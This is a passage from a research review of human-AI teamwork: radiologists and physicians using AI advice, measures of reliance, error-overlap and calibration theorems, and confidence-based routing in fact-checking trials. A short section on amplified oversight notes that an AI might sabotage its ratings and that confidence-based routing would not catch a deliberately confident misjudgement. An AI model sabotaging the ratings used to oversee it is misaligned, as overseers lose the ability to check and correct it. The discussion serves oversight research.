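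Seeing the algorithm's predictions cut the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the algorithm's by 18.3%, but it didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%.

The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with CheXpert's predictions when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, although CheXpert alone did better still on those cases. When its predictions were uncertain, radiologists alone did better than CheXpert, and seeing the predictions made them do worse.

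### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Someone who combined information perfectly would never do worse, on average, for having more of it. To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model to the probabilities they gave for the same patients with and without AI:

log odds with AI = *d* × log odds from own reading + *b* × log strength of the AI's evidence

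The odds are the chance that the abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. Ideally *b* and *d* are both 1, but the estimates were 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading and 0.26 for the AI.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of an abnormality, and the AI provides independent evidence that favours one nine to one. The correct probability is now 90%, but a radiologist who gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 goes up only to about 64%.

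Giving good evidence too little weight can't explain why some predictions did harm. A radiologist who makes only this mistake still adjusts their estimate in the right direction, and adjusting it too little is better than not adjusting it at all. The second mistake is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping pieces of evidence as independent. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already taken into account part of what the AI reports.

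Suppose 10% of patients have some abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%, and the AI also says 30%. The AI's estimate looks like further evidence because it is three times the usual rate. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its estimate adds nothing and the radiologist should stay at 30%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice goes up to about 38%, even when giving the AI's evidence the low weight of 0.26.

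When CheXpert gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their own probabilities, although they should have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated, for each judgment, how someone who ignored the overlap would respond to the prediction.

| Expected response of someone who ignores the overlap | Share of judgments | Change in average error with AI (0 to 1 scale) |
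|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The gains in the first row almost exactly cancel the losses in the other two.

The researchers hadn't registered this model in advance, but it fitted the data much better than versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap. A reanalysis in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Open distrust doesn't seem to be the reason. Before starting, the radiologists saw figures comparing the algorithm with other radiologists, and its output on 50 example cases. In the survey afterwards, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

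CheXpert dates from 2019 and gives only probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to generative AI, which can give reasons for its answers.

### Two measures of reliance

To find out how people lost part of the AI's advantage, researchers need the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer for every case. Each answer can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sets out. The counts below show one way the cases could be divided among these combinations in the invented trial, where people alone scored 70, people with AI 78, and the AI alone 88.

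| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | The AI confirmed a right answer |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | The person spoiled a shared right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | The person resisted wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | The person gave in to wrong advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 10 | The person switched to right advice |
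| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 14 | The person rejected right advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | The person found a new answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Nobody had the right answer |

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures that use only the four middle rows, where either the human or the AI was right, but not both.

- Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was wrong switches to an AI that is right. Here it is 10 out of 24, or 42%.
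- Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right resists an AI that is wrong. Here it is 4 out of 6, or 67%.

They leave out the other rows because when the person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell which of them the person relied on. Simpler measures that include those rows can be very misleading. In the table, people's final answers matched 74 of the AI's 88 right answers, or 84%, but people had given 64 of those 74 answers before seeing the AI's advice, so the 84% overstates how readily they took good advice.

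To beat the AI, people would have had to switch to its answer in more than 75% of the 24 cases where they were wrong and it was right, even if they had resisted all 6 pieces of wrong advice. In the nephrology trial with GPT-5, relative AI reliance, the share of such cases in which people switched, was only 48%.

### Four reasons for holding on to a wrong answer

People may make less use of an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants choose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the topic find that people distrust and override algorithms, and the effect is strongest among highly trained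 experts.

This reluctance may fade with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first but only 12% by the second year, though they must have seen it make mistakes by then. The rejection rates don't show how many of the rejected findings were real clots, so the radiologists' judgment may have improved, or they may simply have become more compliant.

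Overconfidence is a second reason. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on an AI's advice. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) similarly found that, in the chest X-ray data, radiologists who had a better sense of their own accuracy gained more from the predictions. Experience and unaided accuracy didn't reliably predict who would gain, so a hospital probably couldn't solve the problem by giving the tool only to its best radiologists, or only to its weakest.

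Third, people may anchor on their first diagnosis and adjust it too little when new information arrives. One test is to randomize whether the advice comes before or after the first answer, as Everett and colleagues did in their trial with the custom GPT-4. Physicians did slightly better when the advice came first, but the difference was too small to be conclusive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards.

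If anchoring matters, the standard way of measuring reliance may cause some of the under-reliance observed, because people must commit to an answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequence. But anchoring to an earlier answer can't explain all of the under-reliance. In the X-ray experiment, the effect of AI was much the same when Agarwal and colleagues analysed only the first condition each radiologist worked in, before any radiologist had seen the same patient twice.

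The fourth reason is that checking advice takes time, and people may not think it worth the effort. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by offering a randomly chosen group of radiologists a better chance of a $120 bonus the more accurate they were. The bonus didn't significantly change the effect of AI. The radiologists weren't using the AI to save time either, since they took about 4% longer with it. A larger bonus might have worked, but lack of effort doesn't look like the main problem in that experiment. Effort may matter more when people accept advice too easily. Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth more to them, and that interfaces which make users stop and think have had good results. Almost all of this evidence comes from laypeople, who took part in 20 of the 22 studies.

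### Explanations that persuade

Having the AI explain its answers might help people tell when it is right. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 people, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that had most influenced the AI.

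In every condition, people with the AI scored higher than both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations didn't add to the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Having the AI also explain the alternative answer when it was unsure didn't significantly improve the results.

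An explanation can raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance at the same time. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations showing similar examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that point to features of the case (by between 0.3% and 32.9%), and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation (by between 1.0% and 24.6%). Both estimates were very imprecise. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people's reliance slightly more appropriate overall, by 2 to 4 points. But they didn't make people any better at spotting wrong advice, which people overrode 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

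Medical training offers some protection against persuasive AI explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, who used an AI skin-diagnosis tool that explains its reasoning. The explanations had a much weaker effect on people with clinical training, but the effect didn't disappear.

The type of explanation could matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, mentioned earlier, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases with scans. A control group had no AI, and the other three groups saw GPT-4's answer in different formats, one of which was a step-by-step account of how it reached its diagnosis.

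| Format of the advice | Model alone | Gain over radiologists without AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.)

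Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly different from zero. The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the diagnosis was right. The last column only partly supports this, because radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept right advice, and the advice was also right slightly more often. When the researchers kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the step-by-step version, but this also removed the cases where the advice was likely to make the most difference.

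Even with the best format, the radiologists scored lower than the model alone. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning didn't undo the effect of a misleading answer.

### When the advice is wrong

Most trials have tested AI that was usually right, so the worst mistake was to ignore it. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the opposite mistake of following AI when it is wrong. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six vignettes and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

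Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those cases. These averages include physicians who never looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

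The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Its AI was wrong half the time, so it was much worse than the models in the other diagnostic trials. The result does show that bad advice could still mislead these physicians after 20 hours of training.

Experience doesn't fully protect experts from wrong advice either. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

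Physicians may also fail to learn from results that contradict the AI. Vinas and colleagues (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had sorted into two types. The outcomes showed that the treatment worked equally well for both types, but physicians generally went on trusting the classification. In a second experiment, the treatment had no effect, and physicians didn't notice.

These results are more consistent with the X-ray experiment than they seem. Radiologists in that experiment gave the AI too little weight on average, but its advice still led them in the wrong direction on many of the cases where its predictions were uncertain. People can be both too sceptical of an AI's good advice and too trusting of its bad advice, because both errors come from not being able to tell good advice from bad.

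### Why "trust the AI more" is only a partial remedy

In the invented trial, more trust would help up to a point. If people switched to right advice in 18 of the 24 cases instead of 10, but resisted wrong advice in only 2 of 6 cases instead of 4, their score would rise from 78 to 84. If they accepted all the advice, they would score 88, the same as the AI alone. To score higher, they would have to tell good advice from bad. If they did this perfectly whenever they and the AI disagreed, they would score 94.

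More trust in the AI can also do harm if people keep counting the same evidence twice. The radiologist who saw the faint shadow should have kept their estimate at 30% but raised it to 38% by giving the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26. A full weight of 1 would have raised it to 62%. Telling radiologists to take the AI more seriously would therefore help where it adds new information and make their estimates worse where it repeats what they have already seen.

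The economist Gérard Cachon argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that as AI improves, workers reasonably conclude that a careful check is unlikely to find anything, so employers have to pay them more and more to stay alert. If an AI is right 88% of the time, someone who carefully reads 100 of its answers can expect to find 12 mistakes. If it is right 99% of the time, the same work finds only one.

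## When can a person improve on a stronger AI?

Suppose a person is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and an AI is right on 90%. The person sees the AI's answer to each case and can overrule it. Whether this team can score above 90% depends partly on error overlap, meaning how often both are wrong on the same cases. If their errors are independent, the person is right 80% of the time whether or not the AI is. If they tend to get the same cases wrong, the person has fewer chances to correct the AI.

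| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 78% |
| Only the person right | 8% | 2% |
| Only the AI right | 18% | 12% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 8% |

Let *g* be the share of the "only the person right" cases in which the person overrules the AI, and *w* the share of the "only the AI right" cases in which they do. With independent errors, the team's score is

90 + 8*g* − 18*w*

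The team beats the AI only if 8*g* is larger than 18*w*, so the person's rate of wrongly overruling the AI must be less than 0.44 (8/18) times their rate of rightly overruling it. Someone who catches half of the AI mistakes they could catch can reject the AI's answer in at most 22% of the cases where only the AI is right and still beat the AI. With overlapping errors, the ratio must be below 0.17 (2/12), and the limit for the same person falls to 8%.

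To improve on the AI, a person must be right more than half the time when they overrule it. But when the two disagree, the person is right only 31% of the time if their errors are independent of the AI's, and 14% if the errors overlap. Settling every disagreement by coin toss would lower the team's accuracy to 85% in either case.

To improve on a stronger AI, a person must have knowledge the AI lacks, or there will be no cases that only they get right. They must also recognize when that knowledge makes them right.

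### How different do their errors have to be?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five neural networks name the object in distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories such as chair, bear and truck. They then worked out how accurate the best possible combination of two such judges could be. In their model, each judge gets a noisy signal about the right answer. If *h* and *m* are the strengths of the person's and the machine's signals, and ρ is the correlation between their noise, the strength of the combined signal is

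√((*h*² + *m*² − 2ρ*hm*) / (1 − ρ²))

On a yes-or-no question, 80% accuracy corresponds to a strength of 0.84, and 90% accuracy to 1.28. Putting these strengths into the formula gives the best score the team in the example could reach.

| Correlation between the person's and the AI's noise | Best possible team score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% |
| 0.2 | 92.1% |
| 0.4 | 90.8% |
| 0.66 | 90.0% |

Even with independent errors, the team can't reach 98%, the score it would get by always choosing the right member, because nobody can be sure which member is right. The gain disappears when the correlation equals *h*/*m*, here 0.66. The correlation is about 0.8 in the overlapping version of the example, so under this model the person can't improve on the AI by overruling it when they feel confident. They would need some other clue to where the AI goes wrong.

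In the photograph experiment, the correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a machine, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. People and machines saw the same pictures, so the person's contribution came from processing them differently. Asking people how confident they were also helped. On the most distorted photographs, adding their ratings to the simplest combination that used the machines' confidence raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 72.2%.

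Steyvers and colleagues use a different test of complementarity from the ones in this report. A person and a machine pass if together they beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. In their results, this happened only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate, so the 80/90 team would probably fail. With the correlations from their predictions (0.33 between person and machine, 0.71 between machines), the formula gives 91.2% for the person and the AI, and 91.7% for two AIs that are each right 90% of the time. The second AI is a slightly better partner than the person, even though its errors are much more similar to the first AI's.

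These figures assume that something combines the two signals perfectly and knows how correlated they are. A person reading an AI's advice does neither, so the figures are upper limits.

### Information the AI doesn't have

A person's errors are likely to differ more from the AI's if the person has facts that the AI never received. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for evidence of this among 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Hospitals can use a risk score with nine inputs to help decide whom to admit. The researchers sorted the patients into 669 groups, each with identical inputs, so no algorithm using only those inputs could tell the patients in a group apart. Physicians' decisions to admit or discharge still gave some information about which patients within a group would do badly.

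Physicians therefore seem to have noticed things the score left out. But an AI that read the whole medical record might pick up some of them. Hospitals may also be more likely to learn of a bad outcome in a patient they admitted. Most groups contained only a handful of patients, so the data can't show which kinds of patient would benefit most from a physician's opinion.

Independent information can be very valuable even when neither the person nor the AI can draw a firm conclusion alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%, probably too low to justify treatment. If both flag it independently,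 the chance is 83%. But if the doctor is just responding to the same scan as the AI, the second flag adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5%.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that following whoever is more confident is not a safe way to choose between two answers, even if both members are calibrated. A member is calibrated if, for example, when they give a probability of 80%, the answer turns out to be yes 80% of the time. The following example uses the paper's method of construction and has 32 cases, with both members perfectly calibrated.

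| Number of cases | Right answer | Person's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Answer of the more confident member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 25% | 80% | Yes (wrong) |
| 1 | Yes | 25% | 100% | Yes |
| 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% | Yes |
| 3 | No | 80% | 25% | Yes (wrong) |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 25% | Yes |
| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% | Yes |

The person and the AI each get 28 cases right alone. Following the more confident member or averaging their two probabilities gets only 26 right. A probability of 80% is right on average, but in this example it is always wrong when the other member gives 25%. Calibration describes each member's record separately and does not show which one is right when they disagree.

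The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities from two or more team members into a yes or no. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same member, it is less accurate than every member on some set of cases. It can safely switch only to a member who is completely certain, since a calibrated member who is certain is never wrong. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other overrules only obvious errors. Being 95% sure isn't enough to make overruling the AI safe, because a person may be right much less often on the cases where the AI disagrees.

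The 80/90 team may still succeed, but the theorem shows that it needs something more than two well-calibrated opinions, such as independent errors or past records of who was right when the two disagreed. The theorem applies only to yes-or-no questions in which every error counts equally. If the score is the squared error of a probability, for example, averaging never does worse than the least accurate member.

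Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, make the stronger claim that above a certain correlation between the person's and the AI's errors, no rule that uses only their answers and confidence levels can beat the better of the two. When the person and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no case, exactly one is right. To beat the AI, a rule must pick the right one more often than always picking the AI would, which means more than 69% of the time in the example with independent errors and more than 86% in the one with overlapping errors. As errors become more correlated, more of the disagreements are cases where both are unsure, so confidence helps less.

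Guo and colleagues' threshold for error correlation is of little use when the AI is much stronger. For a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time, their formula gives a threshold of 3.1, which is meaningless because a correlation can't exceed 1. They acknowledge that the formula is exact only when both members are about equally accurate and close to chance. Their word "impossibility" also seems too strong. By the formula of Steyvers and colleagues, averaging two equally strong signals helps at least slightly unless their noise is perfectly correlated. Guo and colleagues give the example of two radiologists who can't gain from working together because each is right 75% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging their signals would raise their accuracy to about 75.2%.

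The threshold makes more sense as the point beyond which the gains are too small to matter. Their analysis of the photograph data fits this reading, since pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 points and pairs above it gained 0.3 points (interval −0.2 to 0.8).

### Can anyone tell in advance where the person is better?

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays, using the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the right answer. On average, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But they did better than every algorithm on the 148 X-rays (29.6%) where all eight algorithms reported a collapse. The measure used gives zero to anyone who gives the same answer every time, so every algorithm scored zero on these X-rays.

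This is useful because a hospital can see when all its algorithms agree before anyone knows the right answer. However, the gain is smaller than it sounds. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so the algorithms were right about those 106.

| Radiologist | Right to overrule the algorithms | Wrong to overrule them | Total right, out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
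| First | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Second | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Third | 8 | 7 | 107 |

In overall accuracy, two radiologists each gained one correct case and another lost nine. Whether a hospital should let them overrule the algorithms depends on whether a false alarm is worse than a missed collapsed lung. But the radiologists had only the X-ray, and might have done better if they had also seen the patient.

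Private information makes it harder for software to decide whether a person or an AI should handle each case. The software should send a case to the person only if the person is more likely to be right than the AI, which it has to estimate from what it can observe. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that this becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and that the software can't get it fully right if the person relies on information it can't observe. For example, if a doctor's advantage comes from seeing how ill a patient looks, software that has only the record can't tell which patients the doctor would judge better than the AI. Routing can still be useful, as some of the experiments in the next section show.

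The doctor can decide instead, since they see both the patient and the AI's answer. They then need to know how reliable the AI is for this sort of patient, which an overall confidence score may not show. Nalisnick and colleagues cite theoretical work concluding that the AI's confidence should be calibrated against the person's own. For example, if a doctor is fairly sure that a group of patients are healthy and the AI gives each of them a 90% chance of disease, 90% of them should turn out to have it.

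### When the AI impairs, complements or replaces the person

The model by Amin and colleagues also includes a common human mistake. The person and the AI each have some evidence about a quantity, and the person already has part of the AI's evidence. The person counts this shared part twice, as the radiologists did in the X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

Let *p* be the amount of information that everybody has before the case begins, *h* the person's evidence, *a* the AI's evidence, and λ the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. With *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*, the average squared errors are

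- person alone: 1/(*p* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1/(*p* + *a*)
- person with AI: 1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²

Suppose that *p* and *h* are both 1 and that the AI has twice as much evidence as the person (*a* = 2). Alone, the AI's error is 0.333 and the person's is 0.5. If the person already has a quarter of the AI's evidence, their error with the AI's help is 0.3125, so they improve on the AI even though they count the shared evidence twice. If they already have half of it, their error with the AI's help is 0.375, which is worse than the AI alone, because the AI already has everything the person knows and the person only adds double-counting.

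The next table shows which arrangement has the smallest error, depending on how much evidence the AI has compared with the person.

| Overlap (λ) | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Up to 2.56 times | Above 2.56 times |
| 45% | Never | Up to 1.55 times | Above 1.55 times |
| 67% | Up to 0.68 times | 0.68 to 1.10 times | Above 1.10 times |
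| 85% | Up to 1 times | Never | Above 1 times |

When the overlap is below half, even a weak AI helps the person. Above half, a weak AI makes the person do worse, because it mostly repeats what they already know and they mistake this for confirmation. Above a second cut-off, which is 75% with these numbers, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI gets stronger, and using both is never best.

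A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse than the AI alone. The only reason to replace people in this model is that they fail to do this, and training or a better interface could weaken that reason. Developers could also build AI that concentrates on what people miss. An online experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that people improved more with an AI that had more of the information they lacked. The experiment compared them with people working alone, so it doesn't show that they would beat the AI.

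Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. But in their model, the AI is limited by the evidence it has access to. If the overlap is 25% and the AI can never get more than twice the person's evidence, it never reaches the threshold of 2.56, and the person with AI stays ahead of the AI alone. Amin and colleagues also assume that the overlap stays constant as AI improves, which would stop being true if, for example, a hospital let the AI listen to consultations.

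The person in the model makes only one mistake and otherwise knows exactly how good the AI is. The real radiologists also gave the AI's evidence too little weight, so the thresholds are a rough guide at best.

### New answers and changing skills

All the arithmetic about overruling assumes that the team must choose between the person's answer and the AI's, so the team fails whenever both are wrong. For the 80/90 team, that happens in 2% of cases if errors are independent and 8% if they overlap. With overlapping errors, a person who caught every AI mistake they could would add only 2 points to the AI's accuracy. A conversation that solved a quarter of the cases both would get wrong would also add 2 points.

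*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves that two parties with different information can improve their accuracy by telling each other their predictions over a small number of rounds. Under certain conditions, they do as well as the best model in a class of models that had all the information from the start. But the proof requires both parties to follow a set procedure. The people who consulted chatbots about gallstones and headaches often left out important symptoms, so an ordinary conversation may fall far short of this result.

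The models also hold the person's accuracy fixed. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) is a theoretical study of workers who lose skill because they rely on AI and do less of the task themselves. A more reliable AI reduces both the need for their skill and the practice that maintains it. Suppose the accuracy of the person in the example fell from 80% to 75%. To improve on the AI, even with independent errors, their rate of wrongly overruling it would have to be less than 0.33 times their rate of rightly overruling it, instead of 0.44. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), another theoretical study, people rely more on the AI as it outperforms them, and lose skill as they practise less. Two people with the same AI can therefore end up with quite different levels of skill and reliance, depending on where they started.

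Neither model measures how fast real workers lose skill. People can also learn where a particular AI tends to fail, which would help them overrule it more accurately even if they got no better at the task.

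## Which ways of organising the work have beaten both the person and the AI?

In most of the experiments so far, a person saw the AI's answer to each case and could overrule it. When the AI is more accurate than the person, this arrangement beats the AI alone only if the person is right in more than half of the cases they overrule. An organisation can instead decide in advance which cases go to the AI and which go to people. In confidence-based routing, the AI handles the cases where its confidence is high and people handle the rest.

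In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written in reply to real users. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers rated every sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

Their AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that they had trained on demonstrations written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs in the wrong format and took the majority verdict. Its confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. If the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 usable runs, the score was 0.61.

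The human raters were 475 members of Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They could search the web but saw nothing from the AI. Single raters were right on 75.1% of the sentences, their majority vote on 80.6%, and the AI on 87.7%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, still below the AI.) Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the raters' majority vote decided the 280 sentences with a confidence score of 0.62 or less and the AI decided the rest.

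Routing worked because people were better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure of. On those 280 sentences, people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using their votes added about 30 right answers, or 1.6 percentage points over the whole set. On the other 1,638 sentences the AI was right about 92% of the time, so people had few mistakes to correct. The method therefore needs a confidence score that falls when the AI is likely to be wrong, and people whose accuracy doesn't fall as much on the same cases.

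Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cut-off after seeing the results for these same sentences, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. But other cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was bad at judging. Nine groups of raters each saw a different selection of its output, and a tenth group had no help. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the groups judged the 280 uncertain sentences correctly.

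| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure is implied by the others in its row.)

Raters who saw everything did very well when the AI was right and much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing a verdict and a confidence score without reasoning also caused over-reliance. Showing only a verdict lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong too, but the drop could have been due to chance. Offering raters a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance.

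This is probably because raters can simply adopt a verdict, and the AI's verdicts on these sentences were wrong 40% of the time. The quotations were real text from web pages, so they could still lead a rater to the right answer when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts avoided over-reliance, but raters did no better than without help, perhaps because they had so much to read.

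The researchers ran the evidence-only version again with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. But people from earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of the 2-point improvement over routing to unaided raters.

A third round supports this suspicion. By then, unaided single raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Accuracy was 90.3% with routing to unaided raters, 90.5% with routing to raters who saw evidence, and 88.9% with routing to raters who saw everything, including confidence scores. On the uncertain sentences, showing single raters everything cut their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

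Jain and colleagues attribute the change to skill. Practised raters had less to gain from quotations they could now find themselves, while a wrong verdict from the AI could still lead them to abandon a right answer. Routing kept working in every round, but the value of the assistance depended on who was using it, so an organisation would have to keep retesting it.

### Why fact-checking is a test of oversight

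Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters can't tell false answers from true ones, training will reward answers that merely look good. Jain and colleagues use the term "amplified oversight" for using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that outperform them at the task. Fact-checking suits this research because the AI already outperforms ordinary raters, but trained specialists can still supply reliable answers to score both against.

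They expect human oversight to remain necessary even if AI becomes the better judge overall. AI judges may have weaknesses that people don't share, people have to be consulted about what they value, and an AI might sabotage its ratings. Routing offers little protection against sabotage, though, because it relies on the AI's own confidence. A case that the AI misjudges with high confidence, whether by accident or on purpose, never reaches a person.

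### Routing on other tasks

Jain also led *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which tested routing on 1,586 questions from eight test sets, including ones on science, long texts and spotting deception. The researchers set the cut-offs on 40% of the questions and scored the system on the rest. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% and the majority vote of online raters on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, but its gain over GPT-5-mini was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

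People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect router would have scored about 78%. But the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception questions its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. The router could therefore rarely find the questions where people would have helped.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had a clearer success with statements drawn from Wikipedia. They used one experiment with 1,501 people to work out a routing rule and then tested it on about 2,000 others, which avoids choosing a cut-off on the test data. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave a probability that each statement was true.

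| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

The AI decided whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest. People who saw a confident prediction from the AI spent less time on the statement and still often overruled the AI, so the system did better when the AI decided those statements alone. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right about 62% of the time. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they decided made no detectable difference.

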